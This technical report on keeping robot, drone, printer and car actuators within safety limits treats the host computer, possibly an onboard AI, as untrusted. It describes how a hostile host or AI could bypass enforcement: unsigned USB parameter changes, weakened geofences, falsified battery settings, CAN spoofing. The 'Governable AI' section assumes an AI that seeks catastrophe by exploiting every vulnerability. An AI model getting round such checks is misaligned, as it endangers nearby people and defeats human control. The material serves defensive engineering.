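An engineer should test signed boot by loading an unsigned image and confirming that it doesn't start, because the upload program can report that the signature check passed before any check has taken place. According to PX4, this can happen on boards that store their firmware on a memory card. The bootloader checks the signature at the next start.

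Debug modes can also bypass the check. Developers need to drive each motor freely on the test bench, and a command that allows this may remain in the finished product. A password on the command helps only if the host doesn't store the password. Leaving the mode out of the released firmware is safer.

comma.ai does this with openpilot's panda board. According to *opendbc*, the company's software for communicating with cars, the panda starts in a silent mode and sends nothing to the car. The host then selects a safety mode over USB. One mode allows unrestricted output, but release firmware disables it. Developers who want it have to compile their own firmware and load it onto the board.

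The host still chooses among the remaining modes, which have different rules for different makes of car. A safety argument for one car must therefore cover the case where the host selects another car's mode. Some rules are also adjustable. Normally, pressing the accelerator ends openpilot's control, but *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* mentions a flag that lets openpilot stay engaged. The company points out that GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot also allow this. The rule that braking ends openpilot's control has no such exception.

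comma.ai relies partly on policy to restrain people who modify the panda's code. Under its *Safety* documentation, modified versions that change the safety code must keep and pass the full test suite, and may not use the openpilot trademark. The company bans violators and their users from its servers. These sanctions may influence developers, but they would not deter an intruder who could load firmware onto the board.

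### Second paths to the motor

Many machines connect their computers through a shared bus, on which every device receives every message. On CAN, the usual bus in cars, a basic message contains nothing that proves who sent it. If the host, the controller and the motor drive share one CAN bus, the host can bypass the controller's limits by sending the drive messages that imitate the controller's.

Mohan and colleagues report that University of Washington researchers, working from a car's internal network, could disable the brakes, stop the engine or brake individual wheels, whatever the driver did. The brake and engine control units were separate from the part of the car the researchers had entered, but they accepted the researchers' messages.

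Giving the controller separate connections to the host and the drive solves this. The firmware copies a message from one to the other only after checking it. comma.ai's wiring harness splits one of the car's buses for this purpose, so that openpilot's commands reach the car through the panda. With this layout, complete mediation depends on the wiring, which an engineer can inspect.

A second radio can bypass a check as easily as a second wire. In Maroochy, Australia, a man who had helped install a sewage system used stolen radio equipment to send commands to it. The central computer could not communicate with the pumping stations during the attack, which caused considerable environmental damage. Limits in each pumping station would have applied to the false commands, but limits in the central computer would not have helped because the commands never passed through it.

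If a later version of FOFOCA accepted movement commands over Wi-Fi as well as Bluetooth, the command expiry and the limits would have to apply to both.

Securing one connection can give false confidence about another. MAVLink, the message format that many drones use, lets the sender sign messages with a shared passkey. According to a user's summary of the documentation in *How to enforce “read-only” to parameters with Secure Firmware + OEM Customization?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, signing does not apply to USB, though it can stop unauthorised ground stations from changing parameters over other serial ports. An onboard AI host plugged into the autopilot's USB port can therefore change the parameters without the passkey.

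An engineer can find paths that bypass the firmware's limit check by starting at the power stage and working backwards, listing everything that can switch it on or change its settings. Examples include a drive's own service port, a factory test program or a charger that can wake the motors. Each path has to go through the same check or be physically absent in normal use.

### Measurements from the host

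Useful limits often depend on the situation. For example, the arm that slows down when a camera on the host shows someone nearby might be allowed to move at 1 m/s in an empty room but only at 0.25 m/s near a person. Its speed limit is L(x, y), where x is what the controller measures itself and y is the value from the host. The safety argument has to hold for every y the host could send, so the guaranteed limit is only the highest value of L over all y. Here that is 1 m/s, the same as if there were no rule about people.

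A value from the host can still make the machine safer if the firmware uses it only to tighten a limit:

speed limit = min(limit from the controller's own measurements, limit from the host)

The host can then slow the arm when its camera shows a person. If the host sends a false value, the limit is still no higher than it would be without the camera. Permission to move at 1 m/s has to come from a sensor the controller reads directly, such as a laser scanner connected to one of its inputs.

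The same applies to the load in the gripper, because the joint brakes more slowly under a heavy load. If the firmware relied on the host for the load, a false report of an empty gripper would make the speed limit too high. The controller can instead estimate the load from the motor current and the acceleration it produces.

An intruder can also falsify a measurement by changing how the firmware interprets it. For example, PX4's sample list of read-only parameters includes the number of battery cells. A four-cell lithium battery at 13.2 volts has 3.3 volts per cell and is nearly empty. If someone sets the number of cells to three, the firmware calculates 4.4 volts per cell from the same reading, which is more than a full cell has. A rule that lands the drone when the battery is low would then fail to trigger, even though the voltage sensor works and the rule is unchanged. Encoder offsets,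 gear ratios and temperature-sensor types need the same protection as the limits that depend on them.

A geofence, which limits where a drone may fly, is vulnerable in the same way. According to PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)*, one setting selects whether the position comes from the autopilot's estimate or directly from the GPS receiver. Another sets how many successive positions outside the fence trigger a response. If the host can change these settings, it can weaken the fence without changing its boundaries.

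Connecting a sensor to the controller keeps the host from altering its readings, but an attacker can still feed the sensor false signals from outside. Feng and colleagues note that false GPS signals can corrupt a robot's position estimate, and that attackers can also spoof lidar, which measures distance with laser light. An encoder inside a joint is much harder to reach. The controller can also reject physically impossible readings, such as a change of 0.1 rad in a millisecond for a joint that never exceeds 5 rad/s, but this check would miss a false reading that drifts slowly.

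### What intruders reached in three cases

In August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to gain full administrator rights on a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that both reached the robot's locomotion computer and an attacker could start one of them from within Bluetooth range. Unitree fixed a related weakness in its cloud service in July, but The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware version, if any, fixes the two flaws on the robot.

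The locomotion computer counts as a host here because it sends commands to the joints. The Hacker News does not say whether the motor drives enforce limits of their own, or whether the locomotion computer can change those limits. An intruder could presumably send the joints any command that this computer normally sends. The case shows that the host layer of a current humanoid was open to intruders, but it did not test the lower layers.

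A flaw in Universal Robots' industrial arms also exposed the host layer. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* reports that an attacker on the same network could run commands on the operating system of the robot's main computer. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and affected all versions of the PolyScope 5 software before 5.25.1, which fixes it. When the flaw was disclosed, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no reports of attacks using it.

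Universal Robots calls this main computer the robot controller, but this report counts it as a host because it runs the operator's programs. The arms also have safety limits on speed, force and joint position. TechRadar writes that the flaw could lead to a complete compromise of the controller and that a compromised robot could injure people nearby. The article does not say whether the safety limits would still hold, and there are no known attacks to learn from.

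In the 2017 Triton attack, intruders went further and reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Such controllers are separate from the computers that run the process, and shut it down if a measurement such as pressure passes a limit. The intruders tried to reprogram them. Some of the controllers detected an inconsistency between their redundant processors and stopped the process. Public accounts mention no injuries or physical damage.

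In that sense the safety controllers worked, but apparently only because the intruders' changes caused an error. An attacker who avoided the error might have left the plant running without its automatic protection. Mechanical protection such as relief valves would still have been in place, but as far as is publicly known, the process never reached a state where it was needed.

### Separate and shared chips

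In all three cases, the intruders' first foothold did not necessarily give them control of all the layers below it. How much a lower layer can withstand depends on how it is separated from the host.

The safety program can share a chip with the untrusted software if the operating system keeps them apart. Chen, Feng and colleagues built a small drone this way in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018), with a Raspberry Pi 3 as its only computer. They ran the complex flight program in a container, a restricted environment that shares the operating system's core with everything else on the machine, and a simpler safety program outside it. The container had no direct access to the sensors or motors. It received copies of the sensor data and sent its motor commands to a monitor, which switched to the safety program if commands stopped arriving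 or the drone's tilt differed too much from its target.

The researchers then attacked the drone from inside the container. When a program there flooded the shared memory with requests, the safety program slowed down and the drone drifted and crashed, although the attacker had sent no bad command and had no access to the motors. With a limit on the container's memory traffic, the drone wobbled and recovered. It also recovered when the researchers flooded the monitor with messages and when they shut down the complex program in flight.

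Chen and colleagues considered only attacks that exhaust resources, and assumed that the attacker could not escape from the container. Because the prototype ran on Linux, that assumption depends on a large amount of code being secure. They recommend using a verified operating system instead, but found no autopilot hardware that supported one.

A separate microcontroller has its own memory and processor, so a busy host cannot slow it down in this way. However, the microcontroller can still receive so many messages that handling them delays the control loop, so its firmware should read a fixed number per cycle and discard the rest. The two chips also need to be electrically separate. If both take power from the same regulator and the host can overload it, the host can restart the controller at any time.

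### Restarting from a clean image

A restart can remove altered code from memory if the controller then loads its program from storage that nobody can change. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* applies this idea to accidental faults. The safety program records the time whenever it completes a task, and a monitoring program refreshes a hardware watchdog only if that record is up to date. If a fault stops either program, the watchdog restarts the whole chip, which reloads its software from read-only memory and repeats any unfinished tasks.

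Work repeated after a restart has to fit into the schedule. In the paper's example, with times given here in milliseconds, three tasks need 1, 2 and 4 milliseconds of processor time and run every 3, 8 and 22 milliseconds. Tasks with shorter periods take priority. Normally the third task finishes after 12 milliseconds. If the chip restarts just before 10 milliseconds, that task loses 3 milliseconds of work. Even if the restart takes no time, the task still has 1 millisecond of work left at its 22-millisecond deadline.

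A hostile host breaks several of the design's assumptions. The analysis requires the time between faults to be longer than the repeating cycle of the critical tasks' schedule, which is 264 milliseconds in the example if all three tasks are critical. An attacker who can crash the chip once can probably crash it again right after it restarts. The design also assumes that faults stop the safety program without changing its output or the sensor readings, but malicious code could run on time, refresh the watchdog and still send dangerous motor signals.

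An external timer that restarted the controller at fixed intervals would limit how long such code could run. But the clean image contains the same flaw that let the intruder in, so a connected host could repeat the attack. The controller also couldn't enforce the motor's limits while restarting. At 4 rad/s, the arm joint moves 0.4 rad in 100 milliseconds, so the controller would have to stop the joint and engage its brake before each planned restart.

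### Governable AI

*Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) assumes a much stronger opponent, an AI that wants to cause a catastrophe, has the complete source code and can find every vulnerability in the system. The paper proposes enforcing rules on a physically separate device and protecting both the rules and the device's software with cryptography.

In one example, a car's sensors and actuators connect only to a device called the controller. The AI runs on another computer and has no direct access to them. A rule enforcement module in the controller checks every command. If a command breaks a rule, the module replaces it with a permitted alternative, which may be to do nothing. A security chip in the controller helps verify the software at each startup.

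Two further computers outside the car sign the rules and the enforcement software. They have no network connection and are switched on only for signing, so the AI cannot connect to them to request a signature. The private keys are on USB devices with their own cryptographic chips. This arrangement addresses changes to the check, second paths to the motors, and forged measurements.

Wang and colleagues argue that the AI could not guess a 256-bit key. Even with a 128-core processor from each of the world's 8 billion people, trying half of all possible keys would take about 6 × 10⁴⁷ years. Common elliptic-curve signatures, such as those in PX4's bootloader, can be broken faster than by blind guessing. The best known attack on ordinary computers takes roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 3.5 billion years at the same speed, although a large quantum computer could do it far faster.

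An attacker is more likely to look for a flaw in the software around the key. The proposed controller runs an operating system, software for the security chip, and an interpreter that turns rules in near-natural language into formal ones. This is far more code than the arm joint's control loop contains, and an opponent who can find every vulnerability would need only one it can reach. The paper includes a formal proof and a prototype, but a proof about a model covers the real code only if the code matches the model.

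Wang and colleagues also state two assumptions that limit the result. They exclude hardware attacks, except those that software can carry out, and they assume that people can write rules that prevent the harms in question. The design lets specialists and regulators change the rules without an engineer, which could make corrections faster, but a lawyer may not foresee that a speed rule prevents a car from clearing a railway crossing.

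### Physical presence and the cost of correction

For a single machine, a key switch or a button on the controller can replace the offline computers. The firmware accepts new limits only while someone holds the button or keeps the key turned, which the host cannot do. Safety controllers like those in the Triton attack have such a switch, but at the Saudi plant someone had left it in the position that allows program changes. A button that springs back, or a permission that expires after a few minutes, would have prevented this.

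The person at the switch also has to know what they are approving. If a technician enters a speed limit of 1 rad/s on the host, a compromised host can send 10 rad/s to the controller and still display 1. The controller should show the value it received on its own small display, or the technician should read the value back from the controller with a separate device before confirming.

These protections make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a manufacturer discovers that the braking value stored in 1,000 arms is twice the arms' actual braking. With remote updates, it could fix them in a day. If someone has to spend 15 minutes at each arm, the work takes 250 hours plus travel, and each arm remains dangerous until it is fixed. If the value is in one-time programmable memory, the manufacturer has to replace the boards.

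Signing keys bring a similar risk. With PX4's signed boot, a manufacturer that loses its private key can no longer sign updates and needs a debug probe to recover each board. ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* warns that a mistake during setup can leave an autopilot inoperative. ArduPilot keeps its own key so that a selected senior developer can help its partners in an emergency. This makes a lost key less serious, but it also lets one more person approve firmware and adds another key that an intruder could steal.

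A controller could accept some limit changes remotely and require physical presence for others. The firmware should accept a remote change only if it allows nothing that was previously forbidden and leaves the safety program everything it needs to stop or recover. Tightening a limit does not always meet the second condition. Lowering an arm's torque limit also weakens its braking, and lowering an insulin pump's dose limit can withhold insulin that the patient needs. Lowering a speed limit usually meets both conditions, but a hostile host could still set the limit to zero, and someone would then have to visit the machine to restore it.

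Where to set a limit can depend on how often it is likely to change. A joint's mechanical range is fixed at the factory, so a solid stop is suitable. A braking estimate may need correction after field tests, so it fits better in signed firmware. The speed for a particular task can stay in the ordinary settings, as long as the firmware clamps it to a limit that the host cannot change.

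## What a new type of actuator requires

Suppose the arm's manufacturer changes the joint so that the host sends torques instead of target angles. The 90-degree bound is still in signed firmware, which the host can't change, but the messages no longer contain an angle to check against it. The joint can now pass 90 degrees without any component failing.

The proof that the host cannot take the machine out of its safe set relies on a function f, which gives the next state from the current state and the actuator signal. A new actuator changes f. It often also adds quantities to the state, such as a temperature, a pressure or the volume already pumped, and the safe set must cover them. The guarantee doesn't extend to the new actuator until someone has worked out the new f, state and safe set, and written limits to match.

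An added actuator can easily have less protection than the original ones. Klipper is open-source software that runs 3D printers with a host and one or more microcontrollers. According to its *Configuration reference*, the owner of an ordinary printer must enter a maximum position for each of the X, Y and Z axes. An extra motor, which Klipper calls a manual stepper, has no position limit by default. Even if the owner sets one, a command can redefine the motor's current position, so that the limit falls at a different physical place.

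### Seven questions for each addition

1. Which quantity does the harm? It may be a position, speed, force, temperature or dose. The limit has to bound this quantity, which often does not appear in the command.

2. Does the harm depend on the present command or on its history? One laser pulse can injure an eye, so a cap on each pulse addresses the danger directly. Heat, liquid and pressure accumulate, so the controller also has to measure the accumulated amount or keep a total.

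3. What can the controller measure itself? Without a sensor for the harmful quantity, it needs a bound that works without measurement, such as a weaker motor or a smaller tank.

4. How fast does the harm grow compared with detection and cut-off? The quantity keeps changing while the controller detects the problem and the power stage responds.

5. What energy remains when the power is cut? Stored energy can keep a machine moving, heating or pressing.

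6. Which control modes exist, and who can switch them? Each mode gives the command a different meaning and may need different limits.

7. Does the output stay disabled until its limits are installed? If it doesn't, the actuator is unprotected after every restart, and a forgotten limit may go unnoticed.

The questions about speed and stored energy determine where to set a trip. If r is the fastest rate at which the quantity can grow, t the time for detection and cut-off, and e the further increase from stored energy, then:

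trip level ≤ harmful level − rt − e

The stop procedure must also cover the new actuator. The robot software Beam Bots assigns each piece of hardware to exactly one component, which must be able to make it safe. When several servos share a cable, the component responsible for the cable switches them all off. Beam Bots allows each shutdown routine up to five seconds. In that time, a joint moving at 4 rad/s would make more than three full turns, so shutdown can take far too long even when every actuator is assigned to a component.

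### A joint changed to torque control

In position control, the firmware computes the torque from the difference between the target and measured angles. If the joint passes its target, the torque reverses and pulls it back. Clamping the target to 90 degrees therefore keeps the joint in range if the speed limit drops as the joint approaches the bound.

In torque control, the host sets the torque directly. Suppose the joint is at rest at 50 degrees, gravity has no effect, and the firmware caps the host's torque at a quarter of the maximum. The joint can then accelerate at 5 rad/s² instead of 20. If the host keeps requesting the maximum permitted torque, the joint passes 90 degrees after about half a second, at 2.6 rad/s. Even with full braking from that moment, it stops 10 degrees beyond the 90-degree bound, although all the host's commands were within the cap.

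The firmware has to compare the joint's measured speed with the speed limit for its position, and replace the host's torque with full braking when the speed reaches that limit. In this example, braking has to begin at about 82 degrees, or slightly earlier to allow for the reaction time. If the quarter-torque cap also applied to braking, braking would have to begin at 70 degrees. The cap should therefore apply to the host's requests, not to the firmware's braking.

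Many robot joints accept a mixture of position and torque commands:

torque = k(target angle − measured angle) − damping × speed + extra torque

Here, the host may choose the stiffness k and the extra torque as well as the target. With k = 50 newton-metres per radian and 10 newton-metres of extra torque, a joint whose target is 90 degrees comes to rest 0.2 radians beyond it, at about 101 degrees. If the host sets k to zero, neither the target nor a clamp on it has any effect.

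Switching to torque control also changes what the firmware should do when commands expire. In position control, it can hold the last target if the host stops sending commands, but holding the last torque would keep accelerating the joint. Setting the torque to zero lets a raised arm fall. The controller therefore has to brake and hold the joint without the host, even though the host normally controls the torque.

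If the machine needs both modes, the firmware should switch only while the joint is at rest, and apply the new mode's limits before accepting commands in that mode. Some motor drives store the mode in their own settings. The host must not be able to write to that setting, because it could then change the meaning of commands the controller has already approved. If a product uses only one mode, the manufacturer can leave the others out of the firmware.

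### A heater whose sensor has come loose

A 40-watt heater delivers 800 joules in 20 seconds. Aluminium needs about 0.9 joules to warm one gram by one kelvin (K), so a 100-gram block needs 90 joules per kelvin. Starting at room temperature, where it loses little heat, the block should warm by about 9 K. If the temperature reading stays flat, either the sensor has come loose or the heater isn't working, and in both cases the firmware should cut the power.

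The expected rise shrinks as the block gets hotter. If the block loses 0.15 watts for every kelvin above a room temperature of 20 °C, it loses 27 watts at 200 °C, and the remaining 13 watts warm it by only 2.9 K in 20 seconds. A check that always required a 9 K rise would shut down a working heater, so the threshold has to be lower or depend on the temperature.

Marlin is open-source firmware that runs on a printer's microcontroller. Marlin's *Configuration adv* explains that if a thermistor, a resistor used as a temperature sensor, falls out of place, it reads room temperature and the firmware keeps the heater on. To catch this failure once the heater has reached its target, Marlin halts the machine if the reading stays more than 4 °C too low for 40 seconds, under the settings shown there. A second check requires the temperature to rise by a set amount within a set time whenever a command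 raises the target.

A heater needs a warm-up check as well as a thermal runaway check, because the runaway check starts only once the temperature reading reaches the target, which never happens if the sensor is loose from the start. In *Combine thermal runaway and watch-period*, Lahteine changed Marlin so that enabling thermal protection for the print head also enables its warm-up check.

Klipper has a similar check, but it runs on the host, in *verify_heater.py* (O'Connor, 2018). By default, the print head has to gain at least 2 °C every 20 seconds during warm-up, and a heated bed has to gain the same amount every 60 seconds. The aluminium block would pass easily when heating from cold. With a loose sensor, Klipper would shut down after about 21 seconds.

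After warm-up, the program checks the reading once a second. If the reading is more than 5 °C below the target, the program adds the shortfall beyond 5 °C to a running total, and it shuts the printer down when the total reaches 120. A reading 10 °C too low therefore causes a shutdown after 24 seconds, and one 6 °C too low after two minutes. If a slipping sensor reads 4 °C too low, the check never triggers a shutdown.

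Klipper's *MCU commands* describes two protections that run on the microcontroller. One shuts the machine down if a temperature reading leaves an allowed range. The other limits how long an output can stay on without a new command from the host.

| Protection in Klipper | Faults it can detect | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed temperature range | Overheating with a working sensor; a broken sensor wire | Controller |
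| Maximum on-time without an update | A host that has stopped sending commands | Controller |
| Heating rate and distance from target | A loose sensor; a dead heater | Host |

A compromised host can therefore disable the only check that detects a loose sensor. It can also weaken the checks on the controller, because the controller powers up with no configuration and gets its limits from the host. The controller stores a checksum of its configuration, which lets the host confirm that its settings are in place but not that they are safe. If the host is untrusted, the firmware should contain its own maximum temperature and clamp any range the host sends.

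An accidental host fault can also keep the expiry from taking effect. In the forum thread *[BUG] Klipper does not properly turn off heaters on host crash*, a user reported that a Raspberry Pi locked up and left the print head at 215 °C and the bed at 65 °C. O'Connor, Klipper's developer, agreed that the main program could freeze while a background thread kept renewing the heater commands. He did not consider this serious, since the heaters would hold the last temperature requested, but he proposed a change that stops the heating when the main program appears unresponsive. That change also runs on the host, so it does not protect against an intruder.

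Each output needs its own expiry. In *Klipper does not shutdown pin when host is not reachable*, a user switched off the host and found that a heater turned off but an ordinary output stayed on. Klipper's maximum on-time is set separately for each output, and a value of zero disables it. An owner who connects a pump to an ordinary output may wrongly assume that the pump has the same protection as a heater.

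Marlin runs temperature control on the microcontroller, so its heaters can stay hot without a host. Marlin's *M86* documents an idle timeout that lowers the temperatures after a chosen period. In one example, the firmware waits four minutes, then reduces the print head to 40 °C and the bed to 30 °C. The timeout helps if the host stops sending commands, but a hostile host can change it because its values are set by a command.

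Detection also has to be fast enough for the particular heater. Suppose the sensor falls off while the block is at 200 °C, and the firmware applies full power for 40 seconds before it halts. The 100-gram block warms by about 6 K, but a 20-gram block with the same heat losses warms by about 25 K. Now suppose that 200 °C is the harmful level for the 100-gram block, cut-off takes 2 seconds, and heat left in the element then adds 4 K. At the cold heating rate of 0.44 K per second, the block warms by about 0.9 K (rt) during those 2 seconds, so the trip level should be no higher than about 195 °C.

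A power cap can protect the block even without a sensor. At full power, the block would level off at about 287 °C. At 67% of full power, it would stay just below 200 °C however long the host left the power on. These temperatures depend on the heat losses, so the engineer has to measure them in the worst case, perhaps with the fan off and the block covered.

None of these limits helps if the electronic switch that feeds the heater fails in the "on" position. The firmware then detects the overheating but cannot stop it. A thermal fuse or a second switch in series can cut the power.

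Engineers have to test the protection on every heater they add, even when the firmware is the same. In *Verifying Firmware Safety Features*, a user of a Duet 3 printer board reported that heating the print head with no heater connected caused an error within seconds, but doing the same for the bed caused no error after ten minutes. The user also found that a fault in one heater left the other one on. In Marlin, the heated bed and heated chamber incorrectly shared the same protection until *Improve temperature runaway and idle timeout* (ellensp, 2020) separated them.

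### A dosing pump and its running total

Suppose a pump adds acid to a water tank. Its firmware rejects any command for more than 0.5 millilitres (mL), but the host can send ten commands a minute, so the pump can deliver 5 mL a minute. If the tank can safely take 20 mL an hour, the host can exceed that amount in just over four minutes without sending a command the firmware would reject.

Klipper's default settings for plastic filament have the same gap. A move that only feeds or retracts filament is limited to 50 millimetres, but the settings include no limit on how many such moves can run in a row.

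A counter that resets on the hour would not be enough for the acid pump. The host could deliver 20 mL between 10:55 and 10:59 and another 20 mL between 11:00 and 11:04. The firmware needs a rolling total, which covers the last hour at every moment. A simple version stores one number, which rises with each dose and falls at a steady rate:

```
when a command asks for a dose:
    level = max(0, level - rate * time since last update)
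    last_update = now
    if dose is not a number, dose <= 0 or dose > 0.5 mL:
        reject
    else if level + dose > capacity:
        reject
    else:
        level = level + dose
        save level
        pump the dose
```

In any period T, the pump delivers at most capacity + rate × T. With a capacity of 5 mL and a rate of 15 mL an hour, this is 20 mL in any hour. The firmware saves the new level before it pumps, so a power cut in between makes the saved level too high, and the pump delivers too little rather than too much. After a restart, the firmware should assume that no time has passed unless it has a clock that keeps running without power. It also needs memory that can withstand frequent writes. If the pump delivers 15 mL an hour in half-millilitre doses, the firmware saves the level about 260,000 times a year, and ordinary flash memory often wears out after 10,000 to 100,000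 writes to the same place.

The total counts the volume that the firmware commanded the pump to deliver. A worn pump may deliver more or less than that, so the controller should check the amount with a flow sensor or by weighing the bottle. The harm also depends on the amount of acid, which volume measures only indirectly. If someone refills the bottle with acid ten times as strong, the pump can add ten times the safe amount while the total looks normal. An acidity sensor connected to the controller can detect this, provided the acid mixes quickly enough to reach the sensor before the next dose.

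Cutting power to this pump is usually safe, unlike cutting power to an insulin pump, but liquid can keep flowing. If the bottle stands above the tank and the pump doesn't seal when it stops, gravity can empty the bottle. When a blocked tube clears, the pressure behind the blockage can push out several doses at once. A valve that closes when it loses power stops the siphon. A bottle that holds only 20 mL is a cruder but very reliable limit, since no command can deliver more than the bottle contains.

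### Pressure and tension after shut-off

Compressed air can keep pushing after the electricity is off. A pneumatic cylinder with an internal diameter of 32 millimetres and air at 6 bar above atmospheric pressure pushes with about 480 newtons, roughly the weight of a 49-kilogram load. This force remains if the valve closes when it loses power and traps the air. If the stroke is 100 millimetres, the trapped air can release up to about 60 joules as it expands, as much as a 6-kilogram weight falling one metre.

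The valve determines what happens at shut-off. A valve that traps air in the cylinder can hold up a load, but it can also keep a clamp closed on someone's hand. Venting the cylinder releases the clamp but drops the load. A machine with both hazards needs a vented clamp and a mechanical lock for the load. Venting takes time, so the controller should treat the machine as pressurised until a sensor shows that the pressure has been released. The sensor has to be on the cylinder side of the valve, because the supply pipe can be at zero pressure while the cylinder is still pressurised.

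Pressure also depends on the history of commands. If each permitted command opens the valve for 20 milliseconds and adds 0.5 bar, twelve commands bring an empty cylinder to 6 bar. The controller can measure the pressure and block further air, and a mechanical relief valve can cap the pressure without firmware. Restoring pressure after a stop also needs care. A piston normally pushes against air on its other side, so if both sides are empty, it can shoot forward when air enters one. A valve that refills the system slowly reduces this danger.

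In a tendon drive, a motor pulls a cable that bends a joint some distance away. If the cable pulls on a spring with a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a tension of 300 newtons stretches the spring by 30 millimetres and stores 4.5 joules in it. When the power fails, a motor that turns freely lets the cable unwind and the joint move. Gears that the cable cannot drive backwards maintain the tension, so a robot hand keeps gripping. The actuator needs a way for the controller to release the tension slowly, and a way for a person to do so without power.

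An encoder on the motor measures the rotation of the cable's spool, so it cannot show where the joint is if the cable has slipped or broken. The firmware therefore needs a sensor at the joint, and preferably a tension sensor too. Klipper's experimental support for printers that hang from cables has a related gap. It cannot find the starting position automatically, so someone has to move the print head there and issue a command that sets that position as zero. If the head is in the wrong place, every later position is wrong by the same amount.

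A joint with two opposing tendons needs a limit on their combined tension. If each tendon may pull with 300 newtons, the host can tighten both and load the joint's bearing with up to 600 newtons without moving the joint, so a check on motion would miss the load.

### Tools that people can exchange

Changing the tool changes how the arm moves and how it can injure someone. At 4 rad/s, the tip of the 0.5-metre link moves at 2 m/s. A tool that extends the link by 0.3 metres raises this to 3.2 m/s. A heavier tool lengthens the stopping distance, and a hot or sharp one can injure at speeds that were harmless with a gripper.

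The controller therefore has to identify the tool itself. If the host reports which tool is fitted, a compromised host can report a soft gripper while the arm holds a drill. A resistor or small memory chip in the tool, connected to one of the controller's inputs, avoids this. The firmware should treat both a broken wire and a short circuit as "unknown tool", so that it cannot mistake a damaged contact for a valid tool.

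If the tool is unknown, its power stays off and the arm uses default limits. Each default must be safe for every tool that fits the mount, so the braking calculation uses the heaviest tool and the speed limit uses the longest one, even if no single tool is both. These limits may make the arm too slow for useful work, but they let it move to a place where someone can check the connection. If the mount could accept a tool heavier than any on the list, the arm should not move until someone has identified the tool.

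Identification can still be wrong, for example after someone has fitted a new tool to an old adapter, so the controller can also check the tool's weight. Holding up a 0.4-kilogram gripper with its centre of mass 0.55 metres from a horizontal joint takes about 2.2 newton-metres, while a 1.5-kilogram drill at 0.6 metres takes about 8.8. The controller should trip if the motor needs far more torque than the claimed tool should require. This check cannot distinguish a sharp tool from a blunt one of the same weight, and limits on speed and force do not by themselves bound the pressure at a sharp edge.

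Permission to use a tool should end whenever its connection breaks, even for a moment, because someone may have swapped the tool. A blade may keep spinning or a soldering tip may stay hot after the power is cut, so the release mechanism should stay locked until the danger has passed. If a tool has its own microcontroller, the safety argument must also cover that microcontroller's firmware. If the host can update that firmware, it can change the tool's limits, so the main controller has to be able to cut the tool's power without relying on the tool's firmware.

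### One steering motor, three interfaces

A new way to command an existing motor can change its physical effects as much as a new motor would. The electric motor in a car's power steering produces about one horsepower and can turn the wheel against the driver's full strength, though the motor's own control unit normally prevents this. comma.ai has compared three ways for another computer to steer through this unit.

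The intended way to control the steering is to send the messages that the manufacturer designed for driver assistance, such as lane keeping. The steering unit limits the torque these messages can request, usually according to the car's speed. openpilot uses only these messages. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, much of openpilot's protection comes from the car's built-in limits. comma.ai added further limits to the panda after injection testing, in which engineers send extreme commands to see how the car responds.

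Another way to control the steering is to intercept the signal from the torque sensor. Power steering measures how hard the driver turns the wheel and adds to that effort. If a device between the sensor and the power steering unit changes the signal, the motor responds to an effort the driver never made. The limits for driver-assistance messages no longer apply. The added device becomes part of the steering system and, in comma.ai's view, has to meet ASIL D, the strictest level in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262. comma.ai writes that Waymo's early cars worked this way and that it can be safe, but that comma.ai is not comfortable doing it.

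Parking commands allow much more torque, because tyres are hard to turn when a car is barely moving. This is acceptable at low speed, but if the steering unit received a false low speed on a motorway, it would allow the same torque, and the car could leave the road or roll over before the driver reacted. When comma.ai tried this in a Toyota Prius on a closed airstrip, the testers thought the car was about to flip.

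The steering unit should limit how fast the wheel turns, because it can calculate the rate from how it drives the motor. According to comma.ai, a limit in an outside controller is inadequate because that controller would depend on a steering-angle sensor that was never designed for safety-critical use and can fail in many ways.

The motor, wheels and tyres are the same in all three cases, but f in the proof includes everything between the command and the car's motion, including the steering unit's firmware. That firmware applies different limits to each interface, so a safe set calculated for driver-assistance messages gives no guarantee for parking commands. An engineer has to answer the seven questions again for each interface.

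### What a new openpilot car port adds

A port is the code that lets openpilot work with another car. According to *opendbc*, most of it runs on the host, where it identifies the car's model, interprets the car's messages, reads the radar and produces steering and speed commands. The actuator limits are in a separate safety directory, which contains the code that runs on the panda.

A new model from a supported brand can often reuse the brand's safety code, but a new brand generally needs its own. The code has to recognise the driver's brake pedal and cancel button in the car's messages, and let only permitted commands through. It also has to turn general safety requirements into limits on the commands the car accepts. comma.ai limits acceleration to 2 m/s² and braking to 3.5 m/s². If a car accepts gas and brake values instead of accelerations, the code's author has to find values that keep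 the car within those limits. If a car accepts steering torques, the firmware limits the torque and how quickly it changes, and may reduce it when the driver steers the other way.

Cars that accept a steering angle need a different calculation. At low steering angles, the sideways acceleration is approximately:

sideways acceleration = speed² × wheel angle / wheelbase

The wheel angle here is that of the front wheels, in radians, and the wheelbase is the distance between the axles. In a car with a 2.9-metre wheelbase and a steering wheel that turns 15 times as far as the front wheels, a lateral acceleration limit of 3 m/s² allows the steering wheel to turn only about 8 degrees at 30 m/s, but almost 300 degrees at 5 m/s. A fixed angle limit would therefore either allow dangerous steering at motorway speeds or prevent the car from manoeuvring in a car park.

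comma.ai changed its limits for this reason when it added Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. The release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9* (2025) report a new scheme with the same maximum sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at all speeds. The company planned to move other cars with angle control to the scheme, including some from Toyota, Ford and Nissan. So a new actuator can also expose a weakness in the limits for older ones.

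The same release introduced a program that learns how long a car takes to respond to a steering command, which differs between models and even between individual cars of the same model. In that release, the program only recorded its estimates. It runs outside the panda, so its estimates could improve the driving, but the firmware's limits should allow for the longest delay the car might have.

Each car variant needs unit tests, which feed chosen inputs to its safety code and check the responses. The tests must run every line of that code. Automatic tools also check the code against MISRA C, a set of rules for writing safer C programs. A mutation test inserts errors on purpose to confirm that these tools detect violations. Volunteers write most of the code that adds support for new cars, and comma.ai does the final safety and quality validation. comma.ai's *Safety* documentation also lists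 tests in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles before each software release.

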